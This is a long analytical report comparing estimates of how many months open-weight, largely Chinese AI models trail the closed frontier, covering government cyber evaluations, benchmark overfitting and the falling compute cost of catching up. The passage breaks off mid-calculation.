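Epoch AI has not updated its general lag figure since May. Its dated list of work, *Open-weight models*, runs to late October and shows only narrower studies after May. One found open-weight models about seven months behind on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on an ECI built for cybersecurity. Both lags are longer than the general one, which suggests that a follower can be close on average and still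 well behind on a skill that matters for safety.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in the summer led some observers to lower their estimates. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. It applied this estimate to "either" the open-closed or the American-Chinese gap, which is reasonable for K3 because the model is both Chinese and open-weight.

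In September, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time-horizon data and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Dborin's missed date is a reason to be wary of such extrapolation. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

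The main estimates of the lag compare as follows.

| Source | Period or date | Lag in months | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Average over ECI scores, ties count |
| Epoch AI, US-China | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 | Average over days, scores within 1 point count as equal |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 if strictly higher | Average over days |
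| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | 3.4 | Release day of the best open-weight model |
| Dborin | To June 2026 | Just under 5 | Average over 18 measures |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic era, to August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 | Time to pass a chosen closed model |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 | Trends fitted to METR's time horizons |
| Raschka | November and December 2026 | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later | Time since a closed model reached the same score |

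### Unreleased models and training towards the test

All of these calculations measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing its Mythos model and releasing Claude Fable. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would nearly double it, although followers also take some time between training and release.

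These delays probably don't explain why the lag has shortened since 2023, because GPT-4 had the longer of the two. The time between releases is the right measure for the risk of public misuse, since the public can't misuse a model it can't access, but not for estimating when a follower could build what the leader already has in its laboratory.

Missing scores can instead make the lag look longer than it is. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the current gap looked larger than it was, because some strong open-weight models had too few test results for an ECI score. The later study may also have overstated the lag in late April and May 2026, because DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no score.

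Most people allowed to download an open-weight model may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 accelerator chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. The lag is therefore shorter for a well-funded company that downloads the weights than for a hobbyist. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

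The most serious bias comes from training to the tests. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, even if it gets little better at other work. Leading closed labs can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and a longer lag on benchmarks whose questions developers can't see.

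## Measuring the lag with held-out and government tests

Held-out tests help to show whether followers have caught up or have mainly trained their models for the public benchmarks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have evaluated followers' models partly with held-out tests. Their estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about four to about eight months, compared with Epoch AI's (2026) average of four months on the ECI.

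### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%), but scored 40% on a set of hacking tasks, against GPT-5's 73.5%.

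In the best-known result, from May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

CAISI's scoring method uses the same kind of curve as the ECI, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It doesn't estimate a separate slope for each task, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

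The published scores use a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them were held out: a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen, and PortBench, in which the model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

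| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
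| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the last six benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the first three, which largely determine the result. CAISI weights each domain equally and splits that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each alone in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the weight, and PortBench gets a tenth. Together these three get half the weight, though they are only a third of the benchmarks.

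The mathematics tests also have a fifth of the weight, but they are too easy to separate these models well. With this kind of scoring, the information a task gives about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A task that the model solves half the time is about six times as informative as one it solves 96% of the time.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

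According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results indicate that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. That puts the model about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on the tests the American government chose.

Neither party is neutral. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An agency under that kind of pressure could pick tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it published all nine scores, including those favorable to DeepSeek. But outsiders can't check the PortBench scores because the test is private.

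The weighting is easier to criticise, because the statistical method doesn't require abstract puzzles to count as much as all of mathematics. If CAISI had weighted each benchmark equally, V4 Pro would probably have scored closer to the frontier. CAISI also estimated the 32% score on hacking tasks from a subset of them, so that score is less certain than the other two decisive ones.

Token limits may also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. CAISI allowed each model the equivalent of a million tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking tasks, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Equal limits make the scores comparable, but they favour models that reach an answer in fewer tokens. V4 Pro's tokens are cheap, so a limit in dollars would have let it use many more of them than its American rivals could.

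Finally, V4 Pro may not have been the best Chinese model. CAISI calls it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 only days earlier. If Kimi K2.6 was stronger, eight months overstates the lag for Chinese developers as a group, even if it's right for DeepSeek.

I would still expect V4 Pro to be further behind than DeepSeek's benchmarks suggest.

CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. Faulty hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

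### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts the lag at about six months overall and about four months in cyber.

The lag may have fallen from eight months to six partly because the tests changed. The scores published for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, which had a fifth of the weight in May and was one of V4 Pro's worst results. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking tasks, with 39% against V4 Pro's estimated 32%.

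Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capability, but the public can't use them in that form. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone who runs it privately can remove any refusals it does have. A criminal may therefore find a model that is four months behind in capability more useful than a better one that refuses to help.

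### AISI's cyber tests

AISI had tracked open-weight models internally for some time before publishing its own figure for their lag. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave a general lag of four to eight months, but based this on external data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported lags of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

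The first part of the evaluation consists of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
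- 8 for experts with more than ten

Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) placed V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag between five and eight and a half months.

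The second part is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps without help, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, which the headline range doesn't show.

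AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. The simulated networks have no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

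The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' list prices:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar skill | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

At those prices, about 45 attempts with V4 Pro would cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. Tests that give every model the same number of attempts don't measure this advantage, though AISI warns that real costs vary between hosting companies.

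The most important caveat is that GLM-5.2's four-month lag is measured against a model from February. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability later, in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The lag therefore doesn't measure how long an open-weight model would take to match Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast (2026) reported that it released the weights on 27 July. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted how often K3 beat three recent American models:

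| American model | Released before K3 | Benchmarks on which K3 did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claimed frontier-level performance in some categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

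Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim mainly on K3's rank on Arena, a site that compares models' answers. K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in building the visible part of websites, and above Opus 4.8 in general text. These are real achievements, but neither ranking tests long scientific problems or hacking.

Moonshot's 35 benchmarks had similar gaps. scaling01 noted that 24 of them tested vision or agents and none tested cyber or biological skills. K3's lag also varied widely by index. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview until late December, more than eight months after that model's release, but the projection depends on an ECI score converted from Anthropic's index.

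On 23 July, a week after the announcement, the two governments published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76%. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

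K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. If the first closed model to finish was one of the two that made the large jumps in April, an open-weight model did the same about three months later.

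One success in ten attempts shows that K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably, because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is also hard to interpret. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026), the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the last 15 steps are more than half the work.

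The 44-point gap on ExploitBench doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. In CAISI's earlier report, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Both models date from April, so closed models had passed K3's score at least three months before K3 appeared. The lag may be longer, since older closed models may have passed it too. The joint assessment gives no figure in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* judged that the results fit AISI's range of four to seven months, and linked them to allegations of distillation.

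K3 may also be somewhat more capable than its scores indicate. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. K3 also tends to use many tokens, so the 100-million-token limit may have ended some network attempts while it was still making progress. The limit could have affected its average step, but it is unlikely to explain K3's score of 0 out of 41 on the hardest part of ExploitBench.

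### Cyber tests since August

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own figures, which gave the model 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside tests showed weaker results. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading models did better.

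Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, as Barry found in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from October, to March or April. On that reading, GLM-5.3 was only about four to five months behind when Z.ai announced it, close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2, and the rest of the lag built up afterwards.

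Two tests from November found even smaller differences. The evaluation firm Vals built two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), a Romanian news report, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals and a restricted-access version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the model had to get from one company's systems into another's. There, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 goals and GPT-6 Sol met 27.

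The Israeli firm A Security created new web applications for its test, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted weaknesses in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, which is one fewer of the 14 weaknesses in each application. The test included no Anthropic model, and A Security's software gave each model a list of leads, which removes much of the planning that long attacks require. Even so, the result shows that new questions alone don't always produce a long lag.

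A lag in months also doesn't measure how dangerous a follower's model is, since the existence of a better closed model doesn't make the follower's model less dangerous. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. It used a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each level. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same levels on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The result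 is based on about 110 such measurements from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones.

Earlier, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) similarly found that after 11 months, open-weight models still hadn't matched o1 on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The simplest explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. CAISI's results for V4 Pro support this. The model scored close to much newer American models on public mathematics and science tests, but far behind them on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

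But V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The tests on which V4 Pro did badly are also harder than most of the others, and two of them require long sequences of actions. Some of the gap that appears to come from the tests being private may therefore come from their difficulty. The 17-benchmark analysis has the same problem, because reasoning has the longest lag of any category and all three reasoning benchmarks are private.

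Poor hosting is another possible cause. People who run private benchmarks often use other hosting companies to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. Small faults in how those companies run a model can lower its score. Poor hosting could explain some of the difference in the 17-benchmark analysis, but not the similar pattern in CAISI's results, because CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself for both public and private tests.

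Weak elicitation means testers fail to get a model's best performance, perhaps because their software suits American models better or because they stop the model too early. AISI acknowledges a slight effect from this. It probably matters most in long tasks and least in question-and-answer tests. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing the same open-weight models on private tests with and without careful tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

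Some private tests may also favour closed models because they aren't entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and ARC's questions pass through the services of the companies whose models it tests. If this helped closed models reach some scores earlier than they otherwise would have, the measured lag is too long. Overfitting is probably the largest cause of the four-month difference between public and private tests, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of it to overfitting.

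### The 2026 estimates compared

The table includes the estimates from public indexes as well as those from private and government tests. Lags are in months.

| Date (2026) | Source | Domain | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | Epoch AI | General | Average over days on the ECI | 4, or 6 if strictly higher |
| April | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | General | Benchmarks chosen by the developer | About 2 |
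| May | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | Item-response score, partly held-out tests | About 8 |
| Spring | 17-benchmark analysis | General | Time to reach the same score, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Spring | 17-benchmark analysis | General | Time to reach the same score, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| June | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General | Release day, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
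| June | Dborin | General | Average over 18 measures | Just under 5 |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | Item-response score, partly held-out tests | About 6 |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Item-response score | About 4 |
| July | AISI | Cyber | 70 narrow tasks | 4 to 5 |
| July | AISI | Cyber | Simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| July | scaling01, on Kimi K3 | General | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
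| July | scaling01, on Kimi K3 | General | Preliminary ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Summer | Interconnects | General | Judgement after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 |
| August | Cloutier and colleagues | Agents | Time to pass a chosen closed model | 4.8 to 6 |
| September | Mozilla | Software tasks | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 |
| September | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | One benchmark | About 7 |
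| October | Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |
| November and December | Raschka | General | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

The choice of tests explains most of the difference between lag estimates. V4 Pro's estimated lag differs by six months between DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's, and K3's differs by three to four months between two public indexes. In the 17-benchmark analysis, which used the same method throughout, the lag was about four months longer on private tests. These effects overlap, so they can't be added together.

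The counting method can affect the measured lag almost as much. Epoch AI's rule for ties accounts for two months, and the day of measurement accounted for more than three months for Kimi K2.6.

Longer tasks added about two and a half months to GLM-5.2's measured lag in AISI's tests. The subject of the test has no consistent effect. CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in general capability, while Epoch AI found a longer one. Whether a test compares open with closed models or Chinese with American ones makes very little difference in 2026, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

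Real changes in the lag over time are hard to separate from other factors because few groups have repeated the same measurement. The lag AISI measured in cyber capability fell by two to three months between 2025 and mid-2026, but the earlier results are unpublished. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests.

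## What it costs to reach the frontier and to reach last year's level

Record-setting models cost more every year, but followers can stay within months of the frontier because matching an existing model quickly gets cheaper. Both trends are well established, though their speeds are less certain, especially for the cost of catching up. Estimates of how much the compute needed to match an existing model falls each year range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

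### The cost of a record-setting model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs for 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They treated the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Chips lose about 28% of their value a year because better ones keep arriving. For a run that lasts a fraction t of a year on hardware worth V at the start, this gives

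hardware cost ≈ V × t × 0.32.

As a hypothetical example, chips worth $400 million would lose about $32 million in value while training a model for three months. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate.

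Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and networking used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. The cost of the run is the more relevant figure for a company that will use the chips for years, but a newcomer has to pay the full hardware price first or rent, as the Chinese developer MiniMax does for all its research computing.

If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record for known runs has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. The earlier growth rate would have brought it to about $740 million by then. The tenfold figure may be too low, because developers of closed models have published little about recent runs.

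Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Its other figures imply a similar rate of about 3.4-fold (5 / 1.49), because training compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 49%. But if costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the largest run would have cost about $2.6 billion by July 2026. No known run comes near that, because the largest known run has barely grown since early 2025.

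### Experiments cost more than the final run

The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year. All of OpenAI's final runs together cost about half that.)

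The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's models into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs came to 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

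The rest of the money goes on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller overhead, with total development compute only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. But they counted only the work that led to one model, whereas Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research. Companies also pay salaries. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, including the shares they received in the company, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

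Much of the spending on experiments goes to finding out what works. Transformer reported that leading developers test many training recipes before they commit to a long run. A follower that learns which recipes work from a publication, a rumour or the finished model's behaviour can skip some of those tests. If followers save much this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

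Leading AI developers now spend tens of billions of dollars on compute. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any one model, but they do show how much capital the leaders can draw on. The leaders' building plans now total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes as far beyond their current profits.

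### Why an old level gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the falling cost of matching a model into hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency. If i is the investment in dollars, performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time, and their gains multiply. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

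Hardware is the slower and better-measured part. The 49% yearly gain since 2023 is an average over what buyers spent, and it came in spurts as each new chip generation arrived. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times more performance. At 49% a year, the cost of a training run at any fixed compute threshold falls by a third every year, even without better training methods.

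Algorithmic efficiency improves faster but is much harder to measure, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret.

### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold a year

The most cited estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It excludes later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

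Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to cover more of a model's training. They related each model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

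e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The frontier as a whole gained about 0.55 on the same scale, so better recipes account for a little over half of its progress.

The sixfold figure is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best recipes, whether or not they were the most capable, and got about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

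The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The author, Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, asked how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls, rather than how fast better methods advance the frontier. Catching up can be faster because followers can train on a leader's outputs and know in advance that the goal is achievable.

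Scher took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and, for each one, found the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these points gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall across the scores was sixteenfold per year, and an average using weights he chose himself was close to sixtyfold.

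The sixtyfold figure depends on one outlier. At an index score of 45, the line is based on six models released within seven months and implies a thirty-thousandfold fall per year. Without that score, the weighted average recalculated from MIRI's published slopes is about twenty-five-fold. The median is less sensitive to outliers. Scher expected a twentyfold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

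Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, argued that such widely scattered slopes show that the method is unreliable. He first suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew that claim after Scher removed both and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. His other objections are harder to answer. Later models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Still, Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. He predicted that by September 2026 a model could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with about a thirteenth of the training compute. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so the prediction is hard to check.

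Anson Ho, lead author on both the threefold and sixfold estimates, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He guessed a rate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows what each rate would mean for a firm that wants to match a $100 million model one year later, assuming hardware also improves by 49%.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Cost of matching a $100 million model a year later |
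|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5 to 64 | $22 million |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1 to 50 | $11 million |
| Ho and colleagues, best recipes | 9× | 3 to 40 | $7.5 million |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | 10× | 2 to 50 | $6.7 million |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2 to 200 (author's forecast) | $4.2 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 to 200 (author's forecast) | $1.1 million |

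Some evidence suggests slower progress. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the exponential estimates and cites nanochat, a small training project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost. Over about seven years, the cost fell by a factor of only 2.5 a year, including savings from cheaper hardware. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and efficiency may improve faster for larger models.

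Anson Ho thinks part of the rapid measured progress comes from methods that save more compute at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at much larger scales, developers with little compute benefit less from new methods than leaders do. Ho attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data, some of it generated by stronger models.

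It is also unclear whether followers can discover efficient methods themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow such innovation dramatically. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Followers may therefore be able to find many small improvements but have to wait for leaders to make the big ones.

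### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

A single pair of models gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on any fitted curve. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, passed GPT-4's score on the ECI with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 6.4 times less compute, and

6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9,

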